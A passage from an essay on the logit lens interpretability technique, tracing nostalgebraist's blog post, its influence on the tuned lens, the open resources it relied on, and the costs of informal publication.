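The evidence for the post's influence is strongest for the tuned lens. The tuned lens paper cites both the post and the notebook, which recorded the failure on GPT-Neo that the tuned lens corrects, and its acknowledgements mention discussions with nostalgebraist. Without the post, researchers would probably still have read GPT-style models this way by the end of 2020, since Geva and colleagues did. But in their paper the method was an unnamed measurement in a study of feed-forward layers, and researchers might have taken longer to treat it as a general tool and ask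 why it fails on some models.

### What the post depended on

nostalgebraist didn't need a laboratory, but did need things that laboratories had given away. The most important was GPT-2, because the lens requires the model's weights and OpenAI had released them. OpenAI's source code helped too, because nostalgebraist could settle the question about GPT-2's tied matrix by pointing to the two lines where it appears.

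Outsiders could not have developed the logit lens on GPT-3, because only OpenAI had the model. In the comments on the blog post, one reader suggested finding the most likely continuation of a text by following the model's derivatives. Another replied that this didn't sound hard, but that only OpenAI could do it with GPT-3. Outsiders still face this limit with the Jacobian lens, which they can try on open models but not on Claude.

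The 2021 notebook also depended on free resources from others. EleutherAI supplied GPT-Neo, Hugging Face supplied the software for loading different models, and Google supplied the computers on which anyone could run the code.

Readers also contributed to the post, and nostalgebraist thanked Gurkenglas and algon33 at the top for prompting its additional plots. Formal peer review might have led to the same correction, but readers would have waited much longer for it.

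People can also raise unsolved questions on a forum. One reader suggested breaking the embedding matrix down into directions at right angles to one another. nostalgebraist thought this would be misleading. A 1,600-dimensional space can hold only 1,600 directions at exact right angles but vastly more that are almost at right angles, and a model that tolerates small errors can use them all. nostalgebraist expected GPT to work this way and asked whether there were standard techniques for studying it. The reader proposed one but doubted that it would find the larger set of directions.

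Anthropic's researchers took up the same idea in 2022 under the name superposition, and sparse autoencoders are now a common tool for finding such directions. There is no sign that the researchers got the idea from this thread, but nostalgebraist did ask there, in 2020, for the sort of tool that researchers later built.

### What informal publication cost

The code did not last as well as the text. A reader reported that changes to Hugging Face's software had affected the notebook, which relies on packages that other people keep updating and so can stop working even if nobody edits it. The *Tuned Lens* library is somewhat better protected, because its developers offer a container that bundles it with the other programs it needs. But FAR and EleutherAI warn that the library's interface will change regularly.

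The lack of a literature search had a more lasting effect. A search for earlier work on reading BERT's hidden layers might have turned up the paper by Kao and colleagues. nostalgebraist later edited the post to add new plots and the second notebook, but the post still doesn't cite that paper, although a commenter asked for the citation.

Formal publication may not fill such gaps either: the papers by Geva and colleagues leave out the post. But a researcher can at least check a paper's bibliography for earlier work. Someone who follows a citation to the post has to read through the comments to find out about the BERT paper.
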